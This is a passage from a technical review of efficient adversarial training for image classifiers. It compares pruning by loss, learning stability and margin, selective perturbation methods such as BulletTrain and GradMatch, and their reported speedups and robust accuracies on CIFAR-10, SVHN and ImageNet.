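$$m(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y$$

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses this distance as a measure of how vulnerable an image is. No practical method computes it exactly for a deep network. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives an upper estimate, at the price of many passes per image. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses a much cheaper substitute, the gap between the model's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class:

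$$d_m(x,y)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x)$$

This takes one forward pass. A negative value means that the model already misclassifies the clean image.

However, the gap between outputs can rank images differently from their distance to the decision boundary in pixel space. A small perturbation of size ε can lower the gap by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gap's gradient with respect to the image, so dividing the gap by that sum estimates the distance. Suppose two images both have a gap of 0.4, and their gradient sums are 8 and 40. Their estimated distances are then 0.05 and 0.01. The CIFAR-10 perturbation limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, so the attack should succeed only on the second image. The estimate requires a backward pass per image and assumes that the model is nearly linear around the image.

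### Pruning by loss at epoch 3

Kaufmann and colleagues directly compared dropping easy examples with dropping hard ones, using the least compute-intensive of these scores. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks from random starting points, without early stopping. They removed images once, at epoch 3, and tried four selection rules: the images with the lowest loss, those with the highest loss, equal numbers from both ends, and a random selection.

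The table gives their averages over 30 runs for the mixed and random rules, with standard deviations for AutoAttack accuracy.

| Images removed | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack accuracy | CIFAR-10 minutes | MNIST AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.68% | 44.59% ± 0.27 | 30.16 | 70.05% ± 7.29 |
| 20%, random | 73.26% | 39.63% ± 0.62 | 25.58 | 60.77% ± 11 |
| 20%, mixed by loss | 70.71% | 37.84% ± 1.11 | 26.43 | 67.43% ± 9.80 |
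| 60%, random | 64.04% | 33.54% ± 1.30 | 15.96 | 65.50% ± 0.013 |
| 60%, mixed by loss | 50.64% | 25.32% ± 1.43 | 16.57 | 70.11% ± 7.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the mixed rule did worse than random removal at both proportions. With 60% of the images removed, its robust accuracy was 8.2 points lower than random removal's, its clean accuracy was 13.4 points lower, and it took slightly longer. Removing only low-loss images severely reduced both kinds of accuracy. Removing only high-loss images mainly reduced clean accuracy and left robust accuracy slightly below that of random removal. These results favour dropping the hard images over the easy ones, but random removal was better than either.

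The paper's text and pseudocode disagree about which images were removed in the experiment that gave the mixed result. In the text, Kaufmann and colleagues describe dropping low-loss and high-loss images evenly. Their pseudocode sorts images by how far their loss is from the average and drops those closest to it, which would remove the middle of the range and keep both ends. This may only be a mistake in the pseudocode, but the two versions would test opposite ideas.

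On MNIST, the mixed rule removed 60% of the images and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.05% to 70.11%. Kaufmann and colleagues present this as an improvement in robustness, but the standard deviations exceed 7 points, and even after averaging 30 runs on each side, the 0.06-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points. Other MNIST results are also erratic. Random removal of 20% gave lower robust accuracy than random removal of 60%, and one standard deviation, 0.013, is so much smaller than the others that it looks like an error. The data do suggest that loss-based pruning can remove many MNIST images without a large drop in robust accuracy, but it can save little time because training on the full set took only 47 seconds.

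The headline claims also need some care. Kaufmann and colleagues state in their abstract that dropping 40% of CIFAR-10 at random lowers adversarial accuracy by 8%, but their introduction gives 7%. Their main table has no entry for 40%, though a straight line between its entries for 20% and 60% gives a loss of 8.0 points, which matches the abstract. The abstract also gives a loss of 14% when training uses only 20% of the data, and the same line predicts this loss for removing 80%. A reader could easily confuse this case with the table's 20% column, which shows a loss of only 5.0 points when 20% of the data is removed. For MNIST, the introduction attributes the gain in robustness to removing high-loss images, but the figures in the table come from the mixed rule.

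Kaufmann and colleagues offer two explanations for why removing low-loss images does damage. One is that high-loss images include outliers and wrongly labelled images, which make up a larger share of the data once the typical images are pruned.

The other is a toy model with two kinds of feature. A single robust feature equals either +1 or −1 and usually agrees with the label. Each of d fragile features agrees with the label only weakly, with an average of 3/√d in the label's direction and random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the fragile features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses only them is more than 99% accurate on clean data. But with 900 fragile features, an attacker who shifts each one by 0.2 reverses their average and brings accuracy below 1%. The same shift can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses the robust feature withstands the attack.

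Suppose adversarial training has produced a classifier that relies on the robust feature. The high-loss images are then those where the robust feature disagrees with the label. Suppose also that the feature agrees with the label on 95% of images in one half of the dataset and 60% in the other. Disagreements make up 22.5% of the dataset, and 89% of them come from the second half. Removing all the high-loss images leaves a dataset in which the robust feature always matches the label. Removing the same number of low-loss images instead lowers agreement from 77.5% to 71%, which gives the model weaker evidence for using the robust feature.

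This would explain why high-loss removal harms clean accuracy more than robust accuracy, since it discards images from which the model could learn useful but fragile features. It does not explain why random removal did at least as well on CIFAR-10. The toy model also starts with an already robust classifier, whereas the experiment used scores from epoch 3.

### Hard examples in ordinary and adversarial training

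In ordinary training, it is often better to keep the hard images, provided that enough data remains. Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two class-balanced halves by learning stability. Ordinary training on the unstable half gave higher clean accuracy than on the stable half. A plausible reason is that easy images resemble one another, so a model learns little from each additional one.

The preference can reverse when the subset is very small. Shinde and Madabhushi (2025), in *Data-Efficient and Robust Coreset Selection via Sparse Adversarial Perturbations*, scored CIFAR-10 images by their sensitivity to a single-step attack that changes only some of the pixels. Keeping the least sensitive images worked better for small subsets, but keeping the most sensitive ones worked better once the subset reached about 20 to 30% of the data. A model trained on very few images presumably needs typical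 ones to learn the categories at all.

Shinde and Madabhushi use attacks to compute their scores, but they use the scores to choose data for ordinary training. Their results therefore show how well a model learns the categories from the subset, not whether it resists attack. The gains over strong competitors are also modest. The largest gain, 15.1%, is over a selection rule that uses DeepFool, an attack that approximates the smallest perturbation needed to cross the decision boundary. At moderate subset sizes, the scores did about as well as random selection and Forgetting, which counts how often a model misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly.

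Dong and colleagues found that hard images were no longer the better ones to keep in adversarial training. They removed growing shares of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, either at random or starting with the least stable images. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with PGD or TRADES, kept the best epoch and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. Random removal quickly lowered robust accuracy. With PGD training, they could remove the least stable 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet and lose less than a point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing a smaller share of the least stable images raised robust accuracy above that of the full set with both PGD and TRADES.

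These experiments give the strongest evidence for dropping hard images, because they compare subsets of equal size and use AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues nonetheless warn against using the procedure in practice, because it always lowers clean accuracy. They found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training nearly vanishes when both use only the most stable 10% of images, but this comparison doesn't measure how much clean accuracy both models lose by training on the smaller set. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the images that contribute most to accuracy differ from those that contribute most to robustness, so a subset chosen for one may be a poor choice for the other.

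Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest images in CIFAR-10, the 10,000 hardest, or 10,000 chosen at random, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD training, the random subset produced the usual robust overfitting, while the easiest images produced none. Training on the hardest images failed, with worse overfitting than on the random subset, and they checked that poor optimization was not the cause. The hardest images were far less harmful in ordinary training and FGSM training, where models trained on them still reached meaningful test accuracy.

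Training a model only on the hardest fifth of the data is an unusual test because ambiguous and wrongly labelled images are concentrated there. The test shows that these images make a bad training set on their own, but they could still help when mixed with easier ones. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues began with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones. The added images helped only with early stopping. They concluded that hard images can contribute to robustness if training handles them differently. This conclusion is slightly at odds with the finding of Dong and colleagues, who also stopped early and could discard a large share of the hard images with almost no loss in performance.

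Removing hard images looked very effective in Dong and colleagues' experiments but no better than random pruning in Kaufmann and colleagues', although both groups used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured AutoAttack accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the scores differed in quality. A loss at epoch 3 comes from a barely trained model, whereas learning stability combines results from several complete runs. The early loss may mostly identify images that the model hasn't learned yet, some of which it would soon have classified correctly under attack. Pruning by early loss could also remove too many images from classes that take longer to learn, since the pruning rule ranks images from all classes in a single list.

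The type of attack could also matter, because Liu and colleagues found a much smaller gap between easy and hard subsets under FGSM training than under PGD. The absence of early stopping seems a less promising explanation, because if hard images cause robust overfitting, removing them should help most when training runs to the end. So far, the evidence that hard images are dispensable comes from a score that takes more computation than one pruned run can save. The one version Kaufmann and colleagues tried that needs little computation did not beat random removal on CIFAR-10.

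### Why hard images might do harm

Label noise is the most obvious explanation for why removing hard examples could help. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", ordinary training can fit the mistake by making an exception for one point. Adversarial training teaches the model to predict "dog" for every image within ε of that photograph, a much larger exception that is more likely to affect real cats nearby. Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and even wrongly labelled images among the hardest in CIFAR-10 and in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. However, Dong and colleagues inspected their least stable images and concluded that label noise was only part of the explanation. They also cite work showing that only a small fraction of the labels in standard datasets are wrong. Wrong labels could explain why removing the very worst images helps, but they are unlikely to explain why 40% of CIFAR-10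 can be removed.

Ambiguous images can cause a similar problem even when their labels are correct. If a blurred animal looks slightly more like a cat than a dog, a small perturbation may make it look more like a dog. The attack has then crossed the true boundary between the classes, but the model is still trained to label the image a cat. Dong and colleagues note that people also have trouble identifying some of the least stable images after a fairly small perturbation.

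They suspect that the regions of allowed perturbations around images from different classes may overlap, in which case no classifier could be right everywhere in both regions. Literal overlap should be rare, because with a limit of 8/255, two regions overlap only if the images differ by no more than 16/255 in every colour value, and photographs of different objects are seldom that similar. It seems more plausible that the features a network can learn from these images conflict, even though the images are far apart.

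Liu and colleagues emphasize overfitting. They divided CIFAR-10 into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss during PGD training on the full set. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the model began to fit the hardest groups, and robust test error rose over the same period. Dong and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 instead. When training with PGD, robust overfitting disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the least stable images. With TRADES, they had to remove about 50%. Robust overfitting usually persisted when they removed images at random. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that hard images cause much of the overfitting.

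Liu and colleagues' theory suggests why. Suppose images can change along only one dimension, and two training images from different classes lie 0.1 apart. An ordinary classifier can use the whole distance to switch its output between classes. A robust classifier must keep its answer fixed within 0.031 of each image, which leaves a gap of only about 0.037, so its output has to change 2.7 times as steeply. A model that changes steeply is generally easier to attack at new points. For nonlinear models that fit the attacked training data well, Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on this steepness (the Lipschitz constant). The limit rises with the difficulty of the images and with ε.

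For linear models, adversarial training on separable data provably converges to the boundary with the largest margin. Only the training points closest to that boundary determine where it lies, so removing the easy examples, which are farther away, would not change it. But the same analysis, applied to data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, shows that a model trained on harder examples has a larger robust error on new data. Hard examples can therefore have the most influence on a model and still be a poor guide to unseen data, which may partly explain why intuitions about pruning conflict.

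Dong and colleagues suggest that TRADES might reduce the problem. Its penalty term does not use the label, so it pushes the model less to match the labels of ambiguous images. They suggest that this resembles removing hard images, but they had to remove more hard images with TRADES than with PGD before overfitting disappeared, so the comparison is not entirely convincing. They also suggest that adversarial training fails to benefit from the full dataset especially when the model has limited capacity, so a larger network might make better use of some images that harm a ResNet-18's training.

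### The case for images near the boundary

The argument for dropping easy images is that attacking an image seems to waste computation if no perturbation within the limit can change the model's answer. Li and Spratling (2025) found that the model still classified many low-vulnerability training images correctly after a perturbation about 30 times the permitted size. An attack can succeed only on images near the decision boundary, and moving the boundary away from them should make the model more robust.

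Feng, Fan and Sun (2025), in *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, turn this argument into a selection method called VDAT. It estimates each image's vulnerability from its margin, then filters the data for adversarial training, giving priority to images close to the decision boundary. They tested VDAT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They report that it improved clean and robust accuracy, both when training classifiers and when searching automatically for robust network designs.

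The paper's main claim is that VDAT is up to 76% more efficient than the leading methods of fast adversarial training, which need less computation than standard adversarial training. This is more impressive than the same saving over 10-step PGD would be, because single-step methods leave much less computation to save. But 76% is the best case across the experiments, so it doesn't show the typical saving or the saving on ImageNet-1K. "More efficient" is also ambiguous. It could mean that training time falls by 76%, which would make VDAT about four times as fast, or that VDAT trains at 1.76 times the speed, which would cut training time by 43%.

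VDAT seems to contradict the findings of Kaufmann and colleagues, whose worst results on CIFAR-10 came from removing the images the model was most confident about, but the two procedures may differ in ways that matter. Removing easy images permanently at epoch 3 deprives the model of typical examples before it has learned the categories properly. Filtering with an up-to-date margin could let an easy image return when the boundary moves closer to it. It would also matter whether the filtered images remain in training without attacks, as they do in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023), which attacks only the images it identifies as prone to adversarial attack.

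"Near the boundary" and "hard" also mean slightly different things. An image that the model classifies correctly with a small margin is vulnerable, and so is one that it misclassifies without any attack. The first may need only a small adjustment of the boundary, while the second may have a wrong label or look like another class. Learning stability tends to be low for both. A sensible compromise might be to remove the safest images and the most badly misclassified ones. The mixed rule of Kaufmann and colleagues, as described in their text, attempts roughly this, and it did worse than random removal on CIFAR-10. A better score might make the compromise work, but the little direct evidence is discouraging. Some work on pruning generated data deliberately keeps some images that lie away from the boundary to avoid overfitting.

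Methods that emphasize vulnerable images also need testing with strong attacks, because PGD can overstate their robustness. GAIRAT is a training method that gives more weight to images that PGD can push across the boundary in few steps. In tests by Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it reached 59.5% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 52.1% for plain PGD training. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps barely changed its score. Under AutoAttack, however, GAIRAT fell to 32.3%, while plain PGD training kept 48.1%. MART, which emphasizes misclassified images, beat TRADES by 1.3 points under 10-step PGD but lost to it by 2.0 points under AutoAttack.

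The same problem can distort comparisons between pruned and full datasets. Dong and colleagues found that when they measured robustness with PGD, PGD training on all the images often looked better than training without the least stable ones. Under AutoAttack, the advantage disappeared or reversed. A researcher who used only PGD could conclude that hard images were improving robustness when they were mainly making the model harder for PGD to attack.

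## Can the unselected examples stay in training without being attacked?

Pruning usually lowers clean accuracy. Selective perturbation should limit this loss, because the model still trains on the unselected images without attacks. It is less clear whether the model stays robust, because training on clean images also encourages it to rely on features that an attack can easily change.

### The mixed loss and what it saves

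Split the n training images into an attacked set A and an unattacked set B. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, use a loss of the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\,w_A\sum_{(x,y)\in A}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;w_B\sum_{(x,y)\in B}L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

Both weights are 1 by default, so the attacked images have less influence when there are fewer of them. If A holds a quarter of the images, setting w_A to 3 gives the two sets equal total weight.

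If ρ is the share of images in A, a K-step attack takes an average of 1 + ρK passes per image. Attacking half the images with 10 steps takes 6 passes instead of 11, which is the 45% saving from the earlier worked example and makes training 1.83 times as fast. The attack computation halves, but the total falls by slightly less because every image still needs a pass for the update. Dropping the clean half would reduce the average to 5.5, so keeping it adds only half a pass per image. The saving is smaller with a single-step attack, where attacking half the images reduces the average from 2 passes to 1.5.

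### How far robustness spreads

Many selective methods choose A again for each batch, so over a full run the model may train on attacked versions of nearly every image. Losch and colleagues fixed A before training and never attacked the rest, which is a stricter test of whether robustness learned on some images carries over to others. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 7-step PGD, stopped early and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Their main experiments limit the overall length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm) to ε = 0.5, rather than limiting the change to any single value.

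In one set of runs, A contained a single class. Attacking only the cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, compared with practically zero after ordinary training. Attacking only the cars gave 17.1%, with 35% on trucks but only 3% on cats. Similarity between classes doesn't fully explain these differences, because attacking cats gave 53% on trucks, more than attacking cars did. In general, robustness spread further from classes on which an ordinary model was less certain.

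Attacking a single class still protects the other classes much less than attacking all of them. Attacking only the cats gave 16% robust accuracy on deer, compared with 60% from attacking all classes. The protection of unattacked classes also shrinks as the permitted perturbation grows. With ε doubled to 1.0, attacking only the cats gave 12.0% robust accuracy on the other classes.

Attacking images from all classes works much better. Losch and colleagues ranked images by the entropy of an ordinary model's predictions, averaged over its training, and attacked those with the highest entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. The table also shows the share of passes that the cost model predicts for a 7-step attack, excluding the ordinary training run needed for the ranking.

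| Share of images attacked | Passes, relative to attacking all | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 30% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 30% | 39% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 56% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 83% | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking a tenth of the images gives three quarters of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. Attacking all the images instead of half adds 2.7 points and accounts for 44% of the passes. Losch and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where attacking half the images also came close to matching full adversarial training.

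Attacking the highest-entropy images gave about the same robust accuracy as attacking randomly chosen ones, at every subset size and on all three datasets. Attacking the lowest-entropy images gave much lower robust accuracy. Losch and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the attacked images matters more than their distance from the decision boundary.

Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, the usual setting in work on pruning, robust accuracy dropped to zero when Losch and colleagues attacked only the highest-entropy (hardest) 10% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They compare this to catastrophic overfitting in single-step training. Using more attack steps and a smaller step size reduced the problem but did not remove it. Attacking random or low-entropy subsets of the same size did not cause a collapse.

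They also tested whether robustness carries over to a new dataset. They froze the features of a selectively attacked model and trained a small classifier on them. Attacking 30% of the original images gave nearly the same robust accuracy on the new dataset as attacking all of them, if the attacked images had extra weight in the loss. When they attacked ten of the hundred CIFAR-100 classes, balancing the loss weights raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8% to 30%.

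### Keeping the clean half or dropping it

These comparisons with full adversarial training don't show whether the unattacked images are worth keeping. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ PGD training. In one version they trained only on the half that GradMatch selected, and in the other they also trained on the remaining half as clean images, minimizing the average of the adversarial and ordinary losses. They averaged the results over five runs and measured robust accuracy under an attack similar to the one used in training.

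| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected half, attacked | 80.67% | 45.23% | 148 |
| Selected half attacked, other half clean | 84.31% | 40.05% | 153 |
| All images attacked | 83.14% | 41.39% | 293 |

Adding the clean half raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points, lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 points, and lengthened training by 3.5%. The pattern was almost the same when CRAIG selected the subset. So the clean images did help the model learn the categories. A larger weight on the attacked half would presumably raise robust accuracy again and lower clean accuracy.

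Compared with attacking every image, the mixed run looks much better. It gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robust accuracy in about half the time, which broadly agrees with what Losch and colleagues found when they attacked half the images. Unusually, training on the selected half alone gave 3.8 points more robust accuracy than attacking every image. Robust overfitting in the full run may have contributed, so early stopping could change the comparison. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that clean images can be added to a coreset without reducing robustness.

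### BulletTrain: varying the number of attack steps

An image can receive an attack with fewer steps instead of the full attack or none. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) varies the number of steps between three groups: outliers, boundary examples and robust examples. The current model misclassifies outliers even without an attack, misclassifies boundary examples only under attack, and classifies robust examples correctly even under attack. Images can move between groups as training proceeds.

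Hua and colleagues tested which examples need attacking by training a small network on MNIST with ε = 0.3. They used a 10-step attack to sort each batch into robust examples, boundary examples and outliers, then set the number of training attack steps to zero for one group and varied it for the others. Attacking every image with seven steps gave 90.6% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Without attacks on the boundary examples, no setting exceeded 40%. Without attacks on the robust examples, the best result was 89.2%. Without attacks on the outliers, the best result was a point above the baseline.

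This sorting would save no computation, because it requires attacking every image first. BulletTrain therefore predicts the groups from the model's outputs on clean images. It uses signed prediction variance, which is the variance of the predicted probabilities across classes, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, the score is about 0.071. If it gives the correct class 0.5 and another class 0.4, the score is about 0.031, which suggests that the image lies closer to the boundary.

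For each batch, the method then works as follows:

1. Run the clean images through the model and label those with negative scores as outliers.
2. Estimate the share of robust examples from a moving average of robust accuracy on previous batches, reduced by a factor such as 0.8 to be cautious.
3. Label that share of the batch, starting from the highest scores, as robust and the remaining correctly classified images as boundary examples.
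4. Attack each group with its own number of steps and update the model on the whole batch.

The estimated share of robust examples starts at zero, so at first every correctly classified image receives the full attack. This protects against poor sorting early on without a separate warm start. TRADES already computes the clean outputs, so sorting adds almost no computation. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* instead runs a simple attack on all the training images to find the vulnerable ones.

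On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues gave boundary examples 10 steps, robust examples 2 and outliers none. In a TRADES run with a WideResNet-34-10, the groups made up 28%, 54% and 18% of the images on average. The mean number of passes per image is then

$$0.28\times10+0.54\times2+0.18\times0+1=4.88$$

compared with 11 for the full attack, a predicted speed-up of 2.3 times. They measured 2.2 times, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD only 0.3 points lower. The two steps on robust examples made a large difference. When Hua and colleagues removed them, robust accuracy fell to 52.1%, about 4 points lower, though clean accuracy rose. Images that already resist attack seem to need occasional attacks to stay that way.

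Robustness also fell only slightly under PGD with 1,000 steps and five restarts, but Hua and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack. GAIRAT also withstood long PGD attacks but not AutoAttack. Unlike GAIRAT, BulletTrain does not give boundary examples more weight in the training loss, so it may not have the same weakness, but PGD results can't show whether it does.

Leaving outliers unattacked does not necessarily conflict with Losch and colleagues' finding that hard images spread robustness better than easy ones, because they measured difficulty by entropy rather than misclassification. An image that the model confidently misclassifies has low entropy, so it would rank as easy in their experiments but as an outlier in BulletTrain. Losch and colleagues also tried ranking images by signed prediction variance to choose their fixed subsets. On CIFAR-100, this gave 22.3% robust accuracy with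 5,000 images attacked, compared with 21.0% for entropy, and the two were practically equal with 25,000.

### Sampling by margin or gradient direction

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, return to the simpler choice between a full attack and none, but sample the attacked images at random with unequal probabilities. Within each batch, an image's probability of selection is proportional to

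$$w(x)=\frac{1}{|m(x)|+c}$$

where m(x) is the output gap described earlier as a cheap substitute for the margin, and c is a small constant. If four images have gaps of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and −4, their probabilities on a single draw are about 78%, 16%, 4% and 2%. Because the formula uses the absolute value, it favours images close to the boundary on either side and gives little chance to both very safe and badly misclassified ones.

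Their alternative rule, gradient matching, compares the direction of each image's clean gradient with that of the batch average. An image's selection probability is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. The rule scores each image separately, so despite its name it doesn't choose images whose gradients add up to the full gradient. It also doesn't account for how an attack would change the gradient. Both rules start with two epochs of uniform random selection.

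The loss is the average attacked loss over the selected images plus λ times the clean loss over the whole batch. Selected images therefore count twice, once attacked and once clean. With a 10-step attack on half the batch, this takes 6.5 passes per image, slightly more than the 6 for Losch and colleagues' loss. In most of their experiments, Ye and colleagues attack only a quarter of each batch, which takes 3.75 passes per image and should save about 66% compared with attacking every image. They report the following results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

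| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All images attacked | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Random quarter attacked | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| Quarter sampled by gradient direction | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| Quarter sampled by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

On MNIST, margin sampling reached 91.25% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 91.14% for full adversarial training and 88.98% for a random quarter of the examples. Taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 figures show that margin sampling beats full adversarial training on both measures and beats random selection by 10 points.

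These results call for caution. Ye and colleagues say they tested with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, but their tables contain only 40-step PGD, so the margin method's accuracy under AutoAttack is unknown. Their full adversarial training is also weak. Dong and colleagues measured 52.1% under 10-step PGD for plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, and the 30 extra attack steps in Ye and colleagues' test are unlikely to explain the difference. Ye and colleagues' model trained without attacks kept 11.55% accuracy, but such a model would normally fall to nearly zero at this perturbation limit, which suggests that the test attack was not at full strength.

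The result for the random quarter is also odd. Attacking fewer images raised clean accuracy in the experiments of Losch, Hua and Dolatabadi and their colleagues, but here it lowered clean accuracy by more than 7 points. Poorly tuned or unfinished training could explain the drop, and would make random selection look worse than it is. Ye and colleagues report one figure per method, with no measure of variation.

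The claimed savings are also inconsistent. Attacking a quarter of the images should remove three quarters of the attack computation, but Ye and colleagues claim a reduction of up to 50% in the abstract and up to threefold in the introduction. In the only full timing comparison, on CIFAR-10, the time fell from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes. They call this nearly a twofold reduction, but it is a saving of 22%, or a speed-up of 1.3 times. Scoring the images may account for some of the shortfall, and a graphics processor may need more than a quarter of the time to attack a quarter of a batch. This short workshop paper gives reasonable grounds for testing margin sampling further, but it is weak evidence against Losch and colleagues' finding that random selection does about as well.

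### Selecting after the attack

Whether a method saves much time depends on whether it attacks examples before or after selecting them. *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2022) attacks every image in a batch before selecting any. It combines the clean and attacked versions into a batch of twice the size, runs it forward through the model and keeps the half with the highest losses. Only this half goes through the backward pass that updates the model.

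The selection method of Mendonça and colleagues saves no attack computation. Their 20-step attack takes 20 passes per original image, and the update would normally take 2 more, one for the original and one for the attacked version. Skipping half of the update saves at most 1 of these 22 passes, or 4.5%, and the actual saving is smaller because the forward half of each pass still runs. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, they measured 19,771 seconds with selection and 20,200 without, a reduction of about 2%. The same method could save far more in ordinary training, where the update is nearly all the computation.

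They report that selection improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy under PGD about the same. Part of the clean improvement may come simply from including clean images, since the comparison model trained only on attacked ones. But they also report higher clean accuracy than with a random mixture of clean and attacked images. The method may therefore help balance clean and robust accuracy, even though it speeds up adversarial training very little.

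## How much time is saved, and how much robust accuracy is lost?

In published experiments, adversarial training on half the images takes roughly half as long as training on all of them, and training on 30% takes about a third as long. The change in robust accuracy ranges from an apparent gain of 4 points to a loss of 8. Much of this spread comes from which attacks researchers tested with and how well they trained the full-data models used for comparison.

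### The speedup to expect

Let k be the subset fraction, T the selection interval in epochs, and s the cost of one selection, measured in full adversarial epochs. An epoch on the subset takes a fraction k of the usual time, and selection adds s every T epochs. Relative to training on all the data, the cost is

$$r = k + \frac{s}{T}$$

and the speedup is 1/r. If selection uses the same attack as training, it takes about one full epoch, so s is close to 1. Keeping half the images and selecting every 20 epochs then gives a cost of 0.55, which makes training 1.8 times as fast rather than twice as fast. With 30% of the images, the speedup is 2.9 instead of 3.3. With 10%, it is 6.7 instead of 10, and no subset could raise it above 20, because the time for selection stays the same however few images remain.

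A warm start reduces the speedup further. If a share w of the epochs uses the full training set, the cost becomes

$$r = w + (1-w)\Big(k+\frac{s}{T}\Big)$$

With a warm start of w = 0.3, the speedup from training on half the images falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. Dolatabadi and colleagues used warm starts of about this length, but their runs finished much sooner than the formula predicts. The table gives their times with GradMatch and a ResNet-18, as a share of full training time.

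| Run | Share of images kept | Predicted, no epochs skipped | Predicted, epochs skipped | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 68.5% | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| PGD, SVHN | 30% | 46.9% | 32.5% | 32.2% |

The likely reason is the shortened schedule described earlier, in which the program skips the epochs between the warm start and the first selection. If selection begins at epoch κE of E planned epochs, the warm start takes as much computation as κkE full epochs, and the subset phase takes as much as k(1 − κ)E. These add up to kE whatever the value of κ, so with n selections the cost is

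$$r = k+\frac{ns}{E}$$

This version fits all three runs to within about a percentage point. For the PGD run on CIFAR-10, s is 0.18 because selection used a one-step attack. If this reading is right, a longer warm start takes no extra time, but the model trains for fewer epochs than planned.

### Results with gradient matching

The next table gives Dolatabadi and colleagues' main results for GradMatch. The first figure in each cell is for training on all the data and the second is for training on the subset. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every robust accuracy is measured against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, within the limit in the third column.

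| Model and loss | Data kept | Test limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | CIFAR-10, 50% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 85.41% → 83.07% | 44.19% → 41.52% | 344 → 179 | 1.93 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | CIFAR-10, 50% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 83.14% → 80.67% | 41.39% → 45.23% | 293 → 148 | 1.98 |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | CIFAR-10, 50% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.75% → 84.54% | 45.08% → 47.83% | 2,060 → 1,032 | 2.00 |
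| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, 50% | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.25% → 83.47% | 45.49% → 42.16% | 2,713 → 1,364 | 1.99 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | SVHN, 30% | ℓ2, 80/255 | 95.32% → 95.57% | 53.02% → 50.41% | 389 → 126 | 3.10 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | SVHN, 30% | ℓ2, 80/255 | 95.77% → 96.06% | 45.25% → 45.47% | 2,714 → 874 | 3.10 |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | ImageNet-100, 50% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.92% → 56.48% | 23.74% → 21.92% | 2,366 → 1,360 | 1.74 |
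| ResNet-34, PGD | ImageNet-100, 50% | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 67.10% → 65.18% | 40.52% → 40.72% | 855 → 404 | 2.12 |

The speedups broadly support the abstract's claim of "2-3 times", although only SVHN, where the subset held 30% of the images, reached a factor of three. The ResNet-34 run took 47% of the full time with 50% of the data, which no version of the formula can produce. Timings on shared machines can easily vary by a few percentage points, so small differences between speedups mean little.

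Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. On SVHN it rose slightly, even though the subset was smaller. SVHN's photographs of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so a model may need fewer of them to learn the categories.

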